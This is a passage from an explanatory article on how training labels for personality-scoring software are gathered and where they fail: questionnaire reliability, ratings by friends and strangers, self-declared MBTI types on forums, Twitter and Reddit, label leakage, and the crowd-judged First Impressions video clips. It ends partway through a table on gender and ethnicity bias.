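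However, Gosling (2003) describes a different ten-item questionnaire as "somewhat inferior to standard multi-item instruments" and recommends it where personality isn't the main subject or time is very short. Personality is the main subject of a study that trains a program to score it. In such a study, a short form saves each participant ten minutes but gives the developer a coarse label that covers little of the trait.

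### When a corrected correlation misleads

A developer can fairly report a corrected correlation to compare studies that used questionnaires of different reliability, or to estimate how much can be learned from a recording about people's stable self-descriptions. The developer should also report the raw correlation, the reliability figure used in the correction, and the source of that figure.

The correction should normally cover only the unreliability of the label, which here is the questionnaire. In the earlier example, correcting 0.45 for the unreliability of both the questionnaire and the program gives 0.60. That figure may interest a researcher, but it describes a program without random error, and clients get scores that contain the actual program's errors. Correction also doesn't make any individual client's score more accurate.

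The choice of reliability estimate can change the corrected correlation a lot. Suppose a program's agreeableness scores correlate at 0.45 with the BFI-10. Correcting with the retest reliability of 0.75 gives 0.52, but correcting with the internal consistency of 0.35 gives 0.76, which makes the program look excellent. With a raw correlation of 0.60, the second correction would give an impossible 1.01, and the developer would at least be likely to notice the problem.

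The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If someone writes a gloomy post and fills in the questionnaire on the same bad evening, the mood affects both. This shared error can raise the raw correlation, and the correction then inflates it further.

Even a careful correction removes only random error. A habit of self-flattery is as stable as a trait, so it counts towards reliability. The corrected 0.54 therefore estimates how well the program reproduces what people consistently say about themselves.

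### Flattery, faking and the people next door

People misjudge themselves in different ways, so two equally kind people can receive quite different labels when self-ratings serve as the correct answer. Luan (2019) notes that some people flatter themselves, others run themselves down and others are fairly accurate, and that these differences weaken predictions from self-ratings. If everyone overrated their own kindness by the same amount, a program's correlation with the scores would not suffer.

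Memory and wording also make self-reports less accurate. Fairbairn and Bosch, in *Lesser of Two Evils*, point out that people are poor at summarising their behaviour over long periods, that the answer options influence what they choose, and that as many as half misreport on some sensitive topics, such as drug use. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Questionnaires can offset this by including some statements where agreement raises the trait score and others where it lowers it, as the BFI-10 does.

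Job applicants have a reason to distort their answers on purpose. Scott Birkeland and colleagues combined 33 studies in 2006 and found that applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher than other people on conscientiousness and emotional stability. If scores follow a bell curve, this would lift an average person above about two thirds of the comparison group. If all applicants raise their scores equally, their ranking stays the same, but if a few mediocre candidates exaggerate a lot, they displace honest ones among the top scorers, from whom the employer chooses.

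One remedy for faking is a forced-choice questionnaire, which makes people pick between statements that sound about equally flattering. It does not remove random error. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* reports average reliabilities from 0.60 to 0.80 in the experiments it covers.

People can also distort a label without trying to impress anyone. A woman who is asked whether she is tidy has to compare herself with someone, probably the people around her. If her colleagues are extremely orderly, she may call herself messy, although most strangers would find her desk immaculate. Steven Heine and colleagues described this in 2002 as the reference-group effect and warned that it can spoil comparisons between cultures. It can also spoil comparisons between professions or families. A retest a month later would not reveal the problem, because she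 would give the same answer, and a program that correctly scored her as tidy would be marked wrong.

Systematic error can also make a program look better than it is. If a vendor trains a program on questionnaires and then checks it against the same people's self-reported success at work, self-flattery can raise both scores, which is the same problem as in Soto's surveys.

Fairbairn and Bosch want psychologists to use more automated measures, arguing that the errors in these measures are more likely to be random. That argument is convincing for software that identifies objects in photographs or measures the distance between people on video, but less so for a personality score. As they acknowledge, developers often train models on human reports as ground truth, and such models can share the reports' limitations.

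### What friends, colleagues and strangers see

If self-reports are flawed, other people may be better judges of personality. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, examined this possibility in three meta-analyses, using ratings of 44,178 people from 263 samples. The table gives the average correlation between a person's self-report and one other person's rating, uncorrected for random error.

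| Trait | Family member | Friend | Work colleague | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Emotional stability | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Agreeableness | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

How well someone's rating of a person agrees with that person's self-report depends more on closeness than on hours of contact. Colleagues may see the person forty hours a week, yet they agree with the self-report only slightly more than strangers do. Spouses agree with it more than parents do (0.50 against 0.36 for extraversion), although parents have usually known the person far longer. The gap between family and strangers is one of the largest for emotional stability, presumably because people share their worries with few others.

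A program whose scores correlated at 0.45 with self-reports would match them better than the average friend does, but this would not show that it knows people better than their friends do, because other people's ratings can predict outcomes better than self-reports. Connelly and Ones found that a single observer's rating of conscientiousness, usually from a colleague, correlated at 0.29 with job performance, compared with 0.20 for self-reports, even though colleagues' ratings agreed poorly with self-reports. For school and university grades, the correlation was 0.41 for other people's ratings and 0.18 or 0.25 for self-reports, depending on which earlier meta-analysis supplied the comparison. The correlations with job performance and grades are corrected for error in measuring those outcomes.

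Connelly and Ones excluded cases in which the same supervisor rated both personality and performance, so observers' advantage over self-reports does not come from one person's general liking for a worker. But the job performance figure for observers comes from only seven samples with 1,190 people, compared with 239 samples and 48,100 people for self-reports. Colleagues might also predict performance better only because they see the person at work. *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?* tested this with 291 raters of 97 people and found that even ratings by acquaintances who knew the person only outside work predicted performance better than the person's own ratings. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

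Ratings by people who know a person do not always predict better than the person's self-report. The two were about equally good at predicting the impression the person made on strangers. Connelly and Ones also cite two studies in which self-ratings better predicted people's daily records of their emotions.

The psychologist Simine Vazire proposed an explanation for this pattern, the self–other knowledge asymmetry model, and tested it on 165 participants in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010). In this model, two properties of a trait determine who judges it best. The first is how easily others can observe it. People feel their own anxiety directly, while friends have to infer it. The second is how desirable or undesirable the trait is. Most people care whether they are intelligent, so self-interest distorts their view of their own intelligence.

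Each participant rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated them too. To measure behaviour without relying on anyone's opinion of the participants, Vazire had them take an intelligence test, join a leaderless group discussion, and give a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies to a stern experimenter with a camera (Washington University in St. Louis, *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds*, 2010). Coders then watched the speeches for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand movements (Vazire, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*, National Humanities Center, 2010).

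Vazire found that self-ratings were more accurate for anxiety and self-esteem, and friends' ratings for intelligence and creativity. The two did not differ for talkativeness and assertiveness, although Vazire had expected friends to judge visible behaviour better. An earlier paper, Vazire and Mehl's *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, compared ratings with recordings of everyday life. Each participant had a device that recorded the surrounding sounds at intervals over four days. Overall, participants and the people close to them were about equally accurate, but participants were better at judging how much they argued, and the people close to them were better at judging how often the participants went to class.

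Vazire found that friends and relatives rated people more favourably than the people rated themselves, so harshness does not explain why friends were more accurate. Their ratings were inflated but roughly tracked the truth, and the most intelligent participants still received the highest ratings. Self-ratings were too high for some people and too low for others, and Vazire told the Association for Psychological Science that on these qualities they had "almost no relationship to reality".

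A self-report can be a good training label for one trait and a poor one for another. It is probably the best single source for neuroticism, because much of that trait consists of private feelings. It is less trustworthy for the intellectual side of openness, because people badly want to have it. Some developers of hiring software train their models on interviewers' ratings instead, but an interviewer has usually only just met the candidate.

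### Trait, reputation and identity

In 2016 Samuel McAbee and Brian Connelly proposed the trait-reputation-identity model, which uses both self-ratings and ratings by others without declaring either correct. The model divides the ratings into what the person and others agree on (trait), what only others agree on (reputation), and what only the person believes (identity). Neuroscience News' *New Personality Model Sets Up How We See Ourselves* reproduces part of their summary of the model.

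Suppose Anna and four friends all rate her as talkative. That agreement counts as part of the trait. If the four friends also find her short-tempered but she considers herself patient, their shared view is part of her reputation and her own view is part of her identity. An opinion only one friend holds counts only as that friend's peculiarity. Researchers estimate these parts statistically across many people, and they need several observers per person to do it. For example, *What defines Traits, Reputations, and Identity?* (Wiedenroth, Connelly and colleagues, 2025) used 1,615 informants for 664 people in one sample and 1,434 for 478 in another.

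The model's names can be misleading, because "identity" includes both self-flattery and true things that only the person knows, such as a fear she has never mentioned. "Reputation" can include accurate observations that she misses as well as unfair gossip. The part that Anna and others agree on could also contain a mistake if they all accept the same stereotype. The model shows where the views differ, but researchers still need evidence from behaviour to establish who is right. In a study of cadets that Medical Xpress (2021) describes, reputation predicted success more accurately than trait or identity did.

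A typical dataset for training a program contains only self-reports, in which trait and identity are mixed together. Some invented numbers show what can follow. Suppose that half the variance in a set of agreeableness scores comes from the trait, a quarter from how people like to present themselves and a quarter from random error, and that the three are independent. The retest reliability would be a respectable 0.75. Now compare two programs:

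- Program A detects the trait perfectly and nothing else. Its correlation with the questionnaire is √0.50, or 0.71.
- Program B detects the trait and the self-presentation together. Its correlation with the questionnaire is √0.75, or 0.87, but its correlation with the trait is only 0.82.

A developer who picks the program that agrees better with the questionnaire will pick B, which measures the trait less accurately. This could easily happen with social media, because people who want to seem kind may both post about charity and describe themselves as considerate on the questionnaire. A job candidate has the same reasons to polish their answers to the interviewer and to the questionnaire.

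In his doctoral dissertation, *Are you who AI says you are?*, Raghavan (2024) applied the model directly to software. He trained two text-analysis models on people's written answers to simulated work exercises and on their self-reported personality. He treated the models' scores as a kind of reputation, as if the software were an observer, and the self-reports as identity. For several traits, the scores agreed moderately with the self-reports and with ratings of competence, but for several others there was no meaningful agreement. The comparison with an observer is also doubtful, because the models were trained on the questionnaire scores, whereas a friend forms an opinion without seeing the questionnaire.

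When a program and a self-report disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. If the program scores a man as anxious and he reports that he is calm, he may be hiding his anxiety, the program may have scored his accent or bad microphone as nerves, or he may be calm in general but anxious on camera. Errors in self-reports are not evidence that the program is accurate. The program could be correcting for people's illusions about themselves, as vendors sometimes argue, but then its scores should predict what people do, or what their friends say about them, better than self-reports do. Colleagues' ratings have passed that kind of test.

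### Why researchers keep using self-reports

Researchers still use self-reports after decades of criticism, partly because the alternatives are expensive. Two observers of the same person often disagree, and Connelly and Ones put the typical correlation between their ratings at about 0.30. Averaging the ratings of several observers cancels some of their individual errors. For k observers whose ratings correlate at r, the reliability of the average is kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.30, it takes ten observers to bring the reliability above 0.80. At ten ratings per person, Park and colleagues would have needed more than 667,000 ratings for their 66,732 Facebook users.

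Observers' ratings can also be biased, because friends are loyal and a job candidate who could choose the friends would choose carefully. Deliberate deception is not always the main reason self-reports differ from other people's ratings. Connelly and Ones describe a 1998 study in which researchers interviewed married couples about the statements on which their ratings disagreed. Most often, the spouses had understood a statement differently or had thought of different occasions. Hardly anyone mentioned faking, though these people had no job at stake. Such misunderstandings are closer to random error, which a longer questionnaire reduces.

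Self-reports also contain real information. They correlate with family members' ratings at around 0.4, and the links to life outcomes that Soto retested held up well. Neither would be true if people's answers were mostly made up. For private feelings, there is often no better source. Fairbairn and Bosch criticize how heavily psychologists rely on self-reports, but consider them very valuable for subjective experience.

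A developer can keep self-report as the label and still improve it. A questionnaire of sixty or a hundred statements avoids much of the noise, and having people complete it when nothing depends on the result removes most of the incentive to fake. Asking a few hundred participants to repeat it two weeks later gives a reliability figure for the actual sample, so the developer doesn't have to use one from a manual. Ratings of the same few hundred people by several of their friends would be even more valuable. If the program's scores help to predict those ratings even among people with identical self-reports, the program has picked up something beyond how people describe themselves.

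## Labels taken from what social media users say about themselves

Long questionnaires, repeat tests and ratings by friends cost too much for most developers who need thousands of labelled people. Most of the large text datasets that researchers can still obtain come from a cheaper method, which is to search social media for people who have announced a personality type or test result and download whatever else they have written. Plank and Hovy (2015), in *Personality Traits on Twitter*, collected 1.2 million tweets from 1,500 people this way in one week.

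These labels are still self-reports, but researchers know less about them than about ordinary questionnaire scores. The user took a test at some point in the past, often an unknown one, and chose to post the result. Researchers never see the answers, so they cannot estimate how reliable the score was. Most of these labels are MBTI types, because a program can easily find the four-letter codes.

### A forum, Twitter and Reddit

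One widely used dataset, called Kaggle after the website that hosts it, contains 45 to 50 posts from each of 8,675 members of PersonalityCafe, a forum about personality types. Basto (2021), in *Extending the Abstraction of Personality Types based on MBTI with Machine Learning*, reports that 21.1% of these members are INFP and 16.9% INFJ. Four of the sixteen types, the introverted and intuitive ones (INFP, INFJ, INTP and INTJ), make up about two thirds of the dataset.

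Plank and Hovy searched Twitter for tweets that contained one of the sixteen Myers-Briggs type codes and the word "Briggs", which people misspell less often than "Myers". They discarded the roughly 30% of tweets that named more than one type, since these usually came from bots or from people describing somebody else or a change in their own type. This made the labels cleaner but also removed some evidence that people's types change.

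Of the 1,500 users, 257 (about one in six) had declared themselves INFJ. Plank and Hovy quote a user who was pleased to get this result because supposedly only 1-2% of the population share it. People like to tweet about rare events, and someone whose test returns a common type has less reason to mention it. *TwiSty* (Verhoeven, Daelemans and Plank, 2016), a later dataset, covers the self-declared types of 18,168 Twitter users writing in Dutch, German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

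*PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PANDORA, the largest of these collections by volume of text. It contains 17.6 million comments by 10,288 users of the discussion site Reddit. MBTI labels are available for 9,084 users and come mostly from "flairs", short descriptions that people attach to their names in a particular Reddit community. The users had not individually agreed to take part. Gjurković and colleagues relied on an ethics code that lets researchers study archived material without asking each person, provided that the research does not put anyone at risk.

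PANDORA also has Big Five scores for 1,608 users, and these took far more work to collect. People had posted them in comments, in whatever form their test produced. Some gave raw scores, some gave percentiles relative to other visitors to a website or a group such as students, and some used only words, such as "rock-bottom". Gjurković and colleagues traced the scores to 12 different tests and converted them to a common scale. They discarded results from services that predict personality from text, because keeping them would have meant treating one program's guesses as the correct answers for another.

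For about 600 of the 1,608 users, no link showed which test they had taken. The team trained a program to guess the test from the way the comment was written, and it did well but not perfectly on comments where they knew the answer. A wrong guess can distort the label, because a raw score of 60 out of 100 might be above average on one test, while most people might score higher on another.

Some evidence suggests that the declarations are more than jokes and wishful thinking. In PANDORA, 393 users had posted both an MBTI type and Big Five scores. Declared introverts scored much lower on extraversion (a correlation of -0.75), thinking types lower on agreeableness (-0.55) and perceiving types lower on conscientiousness (-0.58). Intuitive types scored higher on openness (0.43). McCrae and Costa found the same pattern when they tested adults directly. However, people who post the results of two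 personality tests are unusually interested in the subject, and people who already think of themselves as introverts may answer the next questionnaire to match.

### What a program can score without reading a post

People who discuss their personality type online are not representative of the public, so some labels are much more common than others. This is called class imbalance, and it means a program can score well by always giving the most common answer. In *Psycholinguistic Tripartite Graph Network for Personality Detection*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021) set aside 1,735 Kaggle users for testing. The table shows the score a program would get on each pair by always giving the same answer.

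| Pair | Constant answer | Users for whom it is right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion or introversion | Introversion | 1,339 | 77% |
| Sensing or intuition | Intuition | 1,487 | 86% |
| Thinking or feeling | Feeling | 955 | 55% |
| Judging or perceiving | Perceiving | 1,082 | 62% |

A program that labelled everybody INFP would therefore get 70% of the letters right on average, but it would miss all 396 extraverts. Yang and colleagues report the F1 score, which penalises this kind of failure, instead of plain accuracy.

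An accuracy figure for the Kaggle dataset means little unless the developer says which letter pairs it covers. Shahnazari and Ayyoubzadeh (2025), in *Who Are You Behind the Screen?*, cite an earlier model that reached 88.63%. That would beat always guessing the more common letter by about 3 points if the figure were for sensing and intuition, by 34 points if it were for thinking and feeling, and by about 19 points if it were an average over all four pairs.

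Plank and Hovy did compare their program with giving every user the same answer. The program was right about introversion and extraversion for 72.5% of users, against 64.1% for always answering introvert. On thinking and feeling the gain was smaller, from 58.4% to 61.2%. Even with up to 2,000 tweets from each person, the program did no better on the other two pairs, and on judging and perceiving it did slightly worse (55.4% against 58.8%).

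Imbalance in the training data can also cause errors when the program is used on a different group of people. A program trained mostly on introverts learns to favour "introvert" when the text gives few clues. If half of a company's job applicants are extraverts, many of those guesses will be wrong.

Even a real gain over the constant answer may come from something other than personality. Plank and Hovy gave their program each user's gender as well as the tweets, and gender helped it tell thinking types from feeling types. A program given only text can often infer gender. In *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, Gjurković (2025) reports that programs identified Reddit users' gender with more than 90% accuracy and predicted their age with correlations of up to 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the Big Five. He warns that a program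 may mistake a young person's slang and short sentences for signs of low conscientiousness.

### Posts that contain the answer

Label leakage means that the material given to a program contains the answer or a direct hint of it. The Kaggle dataset is especially prone to this because the members of a forum about personality types talk about their types. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?*, describe three forms of leakage:

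- type names, such as "ENFP" or "introverted"
- type jargon, such as "Te", which stands for extraverted thinking, one of the mental functions that MBTI theory uses to explain the types
- results of other tests, such as a list of Big Five scores, which are correlated with the MBTI letters

Leakage appeared in 31.21% of the Kaggle data and 16.56% of the PANDORA data, but in only 0.62% of the Twitter data, from which Plank and Hovy had already removed every tweet that mentioned a type.

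Developers commonly delete type names before training, as Yang and colleagues did. A filter for "ENTJ" will miss "Te", short for extraverted thinking, which is the ENTJ's main function in MBTI theory. It will also miss partial codes such as "xNTP", which forum members write when one letter is uncertain or does not matter, and which reveal the other three letters. Li and colleagues found one post that listed an entire test result as percentages, including 65.85% for introversion and 79.41% for intuition, none of which would be removed by deleting four-letter codes.

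A stricter filter could also delete words such as "introverted", but it would then remove ordinary remarks that are fair evidence of personality, such as someone writing that she is too introverted for parties. Whether to keep such remarks depends on what the program is for. A recruiter's program will mostly read text by people who never mention their type or describe themselves in these terms, so testing it on text that includes such remarks will make it look more accurate than it is.

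In *From Classification to Ranking*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced type names with a neutral marker and compared ten methods, from simple word counts to large language models. All of them scored higher on Kaggle than on PANDORA. Their own method had an F1 of 80.57 on Kaggle and 66.10 on PANDORA. They think the likely reason is leakage, because forum members' abbreviations, such as "ExFJ" and "xNTP", survive the filter. That is plausible, but people on a personality forum probably also write more about their feelings and habits than people who use Reddit to discuss games or the news. To separate the two explanations, researchers could remove the remaining hints by hand and test the same methods again.

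### Why types are hard to find in text

In *Why Is MBTI Personality Detection from Texts a Difficult Task?*, Štajner and Yenikent (2021) asked why programs analyzing Twitter data so rarely do better than giving every user the same answer. They suspected that tweets contain too few clues to personality, and that the clues people leave in any text do not match their questionnaire results. To test both ideas, they compared tweets with writing they expected to contain many clues.

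Researchers took ten tweets from each of 96 people in Plank and Hovy's collection, six people for each MBTI type. They also paid online workers to write at least 300 characters about their favourite kind of holiday and at least 300 about their hobbies. About a third of the workers copied text from the internet, and the researchers rejected those answers. They kept only workers who had reported the same MBTI type twice, at least a month apart, and chose 96 of them, again six for each type. Two annotators, one with a doctorate in psychology and the other in computational linguistics, judged all the texts after six months of paid training.

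The linguist found too little evidence in the tweets to choose between judging and perceiving for 59% of the Twitter users, and the psychologist for 33%. Neither had this problem with any of the texts about holidays and hobbies, but many of those texts contained evidence for both letters of a pair. One writer, for example, liked visiting new cities but also relaxing by the sea without fixed plans. The annotators marked between 7% and 54% of these texts as unsure, depending on the annotator and the pair of letters. Štajner and Yenikent think many such writers are near the middle of the scale.

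Better texts did not bring the annotators much closer to the declared types. For the people they both felt confident about in the holiday texts, they agreed on judging versus perceiving 78% of the time, but their shared answer matched the declared type only 43% of the time. This comparison covers only about 50 people, so the result could easily be no different from guessing. They did much better on introversion versus extraversion, where their shared answers matched the declared type in 75% of cases for the holiday texts and 77% for the tweets.

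The MBTI's categories, unlike the Big Five, did not come from the study of language, and Štajner and Yenikent conclude that they may have no exact equivalent in it. Or the annotators may have been looking for the wrong things. Štajner and Yenikent had no earlier research on how the MBTI types write, so they based their guidelines on descriptions of how the types behave. They counted mentions of museums as a sign of introversion and the past tense as a sign of judging. If such rules are wrong, two careful annotators can agree and both be mistaken.

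The rules about style are particularly doubtful on Twitter. The guidelines treat exclamation marks as signs of extraversion and grammatical mistakes as signs of perceiving, so most Twitter users would be classed as perceiving extraverts. Style may be more useful in other kinds of writing. In about 10% of the cases in the pilot rounds, a text's content and style suggested opposite traits. One person asked for a well-organised holiday, which suggests judging, in careless sentences that suggest perceiving. In every such case, the style matched the declared type. Štajner and Yenikent note that people can deliberately change what they say but not how they write it.

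The same two researchers later proposed collecting MBTI labels with only four selected questions, in *How to Obtain Reliable Labels for MBTI Classification from Texts?* (2021). A developer would then at least know what each person had been asked. But such a short test probably shares the drawbacks of the ten-item Big Five questionnaires.

### Relabelling the posts by hand

Li and colleagues tried to repair the existing datasets instead. They built their test set, MBTIBench, from Kaggle, PANDORA and Plank and Hovy's tweets, taking six people of each type from each source to remove the imbalance between types. The set has 286 people instead of 288 because PANDORA's test portion contained only four ESFJs. They deleted garbled text, links and any text that gave away a person's type by hand.

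Three annotators with degrees in English then read each person's posts. They had trained under psychologists, using guidelines based on Štajner and Yenikent's method. For each pair of letters, they chose a side and marked it as strong or weak. Li and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the annotators agreed. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.46 for judging and perceiving to 0.55 for thinking and feeling.

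Two annotators who choose at random between two equally common letters agree half the time. A kappa of 0.48 means that agreement is 48% of the way from there to perfect, so two annotators would agree on about 74% of people. Li and colleagues consider this satisfactory for a subjective task. But they had sent judgements they found unreasonable, up to 15% of the total, back to the annotators to redo, which probably raised agreement.

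Li and colleagues report that 29.58% of the original labels were incorrect. Shahnazari and Ayyoubzadeh repeat the claim, writing that users assigned the wrong type to about 30% of samples. In these cases, the type a person had declared differed from the type that three annotators, all strangers, inferred from that person's posts, but this disagreement does not show which label was right.

In all three datasets, the annotators classed more people as extraverts than the original labels did. Li and colleagues attribute this to social media encouraging extraverted behaviour. If they are right, the annotators' labels partly describe how people behave online. For example, the annotators might call a woman an extravert because her posts are chatty and full of exclamation marks, though she calls herself an introvert. She may have misjudged herself, or she may be quiet in company and talkative online,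 in which case her own label is the better one.

The annotators also disagreed with one another almost as often as with the users, if the 29.58% counts single letters and the estimate of 26% is about right. The sample has equal numbers of every type, but a few types dominate the full datasets, so the 29.58% figure does not estimate how many labels in those datasets are wrong. To find out who was right, researchers would need a third source of evidence, such as a proper questionnaire or ratings by the users' friends.

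MBTIBench also replaces the either-or letters with scores between 0 and 1, calculated from the three annotators' judgements. More people scored near the middle than at the extremes, as on the MBTI questionnaire. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the new labels fit the population better. But the annotators could use the weak option either for a mild preference or when they lacked confidence, so a score near the middle can mean that someone is moderately extraverted or that their posts contain little evidence either way.

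Li and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 on these scores, each with four wordings of the request. They compared the results with a baseline that gave everyone the average score. The paper's text and its results table report different errors for this baseline, so only comparisons within the table are safe. In the table, the baseline was off by an average of 2.59 steps on a ten-step scale for judging and perceiving, and none of the 24 combinations of model and wording did better. For thinking and feeling, the best combination reduced the average error from 2.43 steps to 1.99.

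When the models had to choose letters instead, the best combination got 66.7% of them right. This is a better result than the 70% a program could get on Kaggle by always answering INFP, because on this balanced set a constant answer is right only a little more than half the time.

### How recent work uses these datasets

Researchers still train and test programs on these collections. Cao and colleagues used both Kaggle and PANDORA in work presented at a large AI conference in 2026. They trained a language model to rank the three most likely types for each person and treated the self-declared type as the correct answer. They took the usual precautions of hiding type names and reporting F1. Hiding the names removes the most obvious leaks, and F1 prevents a program from scoring well by always giving the same answer. Neither precaution corrects mistaken labels, and some of the method's lead over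 its rivals on Kaggle could come from better use of the abbreviations that remain.

Testing on PANDORA as well as Kaggle is a useful check, since PANDORA has less leakage. A buyer who sees a result for Kaggle alone should ask for the PANDORA result too, and for the score a program would get on each dataset by always giving the same answer. Neither dataset will show how well the program works on job applications or private messages, or on people who have never taken an interest in personality types.

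In his 2025 thesis, Gjurković takes a different approach to the same Reddit data. His system, SIMPA, searches a person's comments for statements that resemble items from established personality questionnaires, and bases its scores on those statements. A reader can look up the statements behind each score, and the system can leave a trait unscored when it finds too few of them. By contrast, a program that must choose between two letters will give an answer even for the Twitter users that trained annotators could not decide on.

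## Labels given by strangers who watch short videos

Programs that score personality from video mostly learn from the impressions of strangers. The largest public dataset of this kind, First Impressions, contains 10,000 clips, each about 15 seconds long, of YouTube users talking to a camera. ChaLearn, an organisation that runs machine learning competitions, released it for a contest in 2016.

Ponce-López, Chen and colleagues (2016) explain in *ChaLearn LAP 2016* that they considered interviewing people and giving them personality questionnaires for their dataset, but decided against it because they found such test results "biased and variable" and could not have interviewed enough people. Strangers' judgements are quicker to collect, but they record apparent personality, not the speaker's traits.

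### How the clips got their labels

The team downloaded 13,951 videos, many of them question-and-answer sessions by video bloggers, and kept 8,581. Software cut these into 32,139 clips that showed exactly one face for most of their length. People then removed clips with poor sound, advertising or abrupt cuts. The final 10,000 clips come from 3,060 videos on 2,764 channels. "Makeup", "beauty" and "fashion" are among the videos' most common keywords, so the speakers are a poor sample of job applicants.

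The labels came from about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw clips in pairs. The instructions asked them to imagine that they were human resources specialists screening candidates whose competence was already established. For each pair, the worker chose which speaker seemed more:

- friendly, as against reserved (extraversion)
- authentic, as against self-interested (agreeableness)
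- organised, as against sloppy (conscientiousness)
- comfortable, as against uneasy (emotional stability)
- imaginative, as against practical (openness)

The worker also chose which of the two to invite to a job interview, and could answer "don't know" to any question.

ChaLearn's *Data description*, the page that accompanies the raw choices, equates each adjective with a trait. This measure is even coarser than the ten-item questionnaires, which have two statements for each trait. "Authentic" is a particularly poor match for agreeableness, since a rude person can be authentic. The last question makes workers treat imaginative and practical as opposites, although many people are both.

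Workers compared pairs of clips because people use rating scales differently. One worker's 3 out of 5 may be another's 4, and researchers can't easily correct for this when a worker labels only a few clips. *First Impressions*, a survey of research on apparent personality (Jacques Junior, Güçlütürk and colleagues, 2018), describes an earlier project in which online workers rated 939 videos on five-point scales and were consistent only about extraversion. With pairs, a harsh worker and a lenient one can still agree on which speaker is friendlier. But if both find young women friendlier than older women, comparing pairs doesn't remove that preference.

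Comparing every clip with every other would take nearly 50 million pairs. *Overcoming Calibration Problems* used simulations to find how few pairs would be enough, and the organisers paid for less than 1% of them. Ponce-López and colleagues report 321,684 pairs. A later count found about 345,000, of which 321,684 have a definite answer for "friendly", so the lower figure apparently excludes pairs marked "don't know" on that question. Workers declined to choose most often on imagination, in about 11% of pairs. Each clip appears in about 70 pairs on average, and only one worker judged each pair.

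### Turning choices into scores

Most programs need a number for each clip, not a list of wins and losses. The organisers calculated one with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which can also rank chess players from the results of their games. It gives each clip a score and assumes that the chance of a worker choosing clip A over clip B depends only on the difference between their scores:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

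Here e is the constant 2.718. If the scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is 0.50. A lead of 1 point raises it to 0.73, and a lead of 2 points to 0.88. A's lead is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A.

Suppose workers judge the friendliness of three clips, A, B and C. They compare A with B three times and choose A twice. They compare B with C four times and choose B three times. Nobody compares A with C.

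- The odds for A over B are 2 to 1, so A leads B by ln 2, or 0.69.
- The odds for B over C are 3 to 1, so B leads C by ln 3, or 1.10.
- Only differences matter, so C's score can be set at 0. B then scores 1.10 and A scores 1.79.
- The model now predicts odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, or a probability of 0.86, although no worker has seen that pair.

When the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, C gets 0, B gets 0.61 and A gets 1. B's score shows only where the clip falls between the least and the most friendly-looking clips in the collection, not that the speaker is 61% friendly.

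Real choices are rarely this consistent. Suppose seven workers now compare A with C, and only four choose A instead of the six that the scores predicted. No set of scores can match all three results, so the model finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. These are 0.57 for A, 0.54 for B and 0 for C. A's lead over B shrinks to 0.03, even though nobody compared those two again.

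Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining First Impressions* that the fitted scores reproduced workers' choices with an accuracy above 0.65, where chance would give 0.50. No two workers had judged the same pair, so to measure agreement the team had 12 people judge the same 100 pairs. They measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are as divided as possible. Entropy averaged 0.72 for "organised", the question with the most agreement, and 0.85 for "imaginative", the one with the least. An 80 to 20 split between two answers gives an entropy of 0.72, and a 72 to 28 split gives about 0.85. The judges agreed more than they would by chance, but a sizeable minority often disagreed with the rest.

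The five scores also overlap heavily. Ponce-López and colleagues report correlations between them from 0.55 (conscientiousness and openness) to 0.80 (extraversion and emotional stability). The average is 0.68, compared with 0.19 for the questionnaires Facebook users filled in for Park's study. Workers seem to have formed a generally good or bad opinion of each speaker and let it influence every answer, which psychologists call the halo effect. Answering all the questions about a pair in one sitting would encourage this. The interview choice fits the same pattern, as Escalante and colleagues found that the five trait scores together account for 91% of the variation in the interview score.

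### One speaker, several personalities

Novikov and colleagues point out that First Impressions assigns personality scores to clips rather than to people. The organisers took up to six clips from each video, and at least two from more than three quarters of the videos. Workers judged each clip separately, so a woman who laughs in the first minute of her video and talks about a bereavement in the fifth can score high for extraversion in one clip and low in another.

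If the label is an impression, neither score need be wrong, because she may really have come across differently. As measurements of a lasting trait, the two scores contradict each other. (Clips from one video also appear in both the training and the test data, which raises a separate problem for anyone testing a program.)

Jacques Junior and colleagues' 2018 survey uses two formulas to distinguish behaviour from apparent personality. Behaviour is a function of the person and the situation, B = f(P, S), while apparent personality also depends on the observer, A = f(P, S, O). The survey cites a study of photographs in which attractiveness varied more between pictures of the same face than average attractiveness varied between faces. Developers who want a label for the person could average many observers' ratings of many clips from different days. That would reduce the influence of any one situation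 or observer, but not of a prejudice that most observers share.

### Whom the workers chose

For four years, researchers who used First Impressions worked only with the final scores. Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020), in *Person Perception Biases Exposed*, were the first to analyse the raw choices. The gender and ethnicity labels they used also came from online workers, so these are perceived attributes too. By these labels, 55% of the dataset is female, 86% Caucasian, 11% African-American and 3% Asian.

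The researchers took every pair with one man and one woman, for example, and counted how often the worker had chosen the woman. They then counted how often the woman had the higher final score in the same pairs. If gender were unrelated to the labels, both figures would be about 50%. The table gives the results for gender and for the largest comparison between ethnic groups.

| Question | Woman chosen over man | Woman's score higher | Caucasian chosen over African-American | Caucasian's score higher |
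|---|---|---|---|---|
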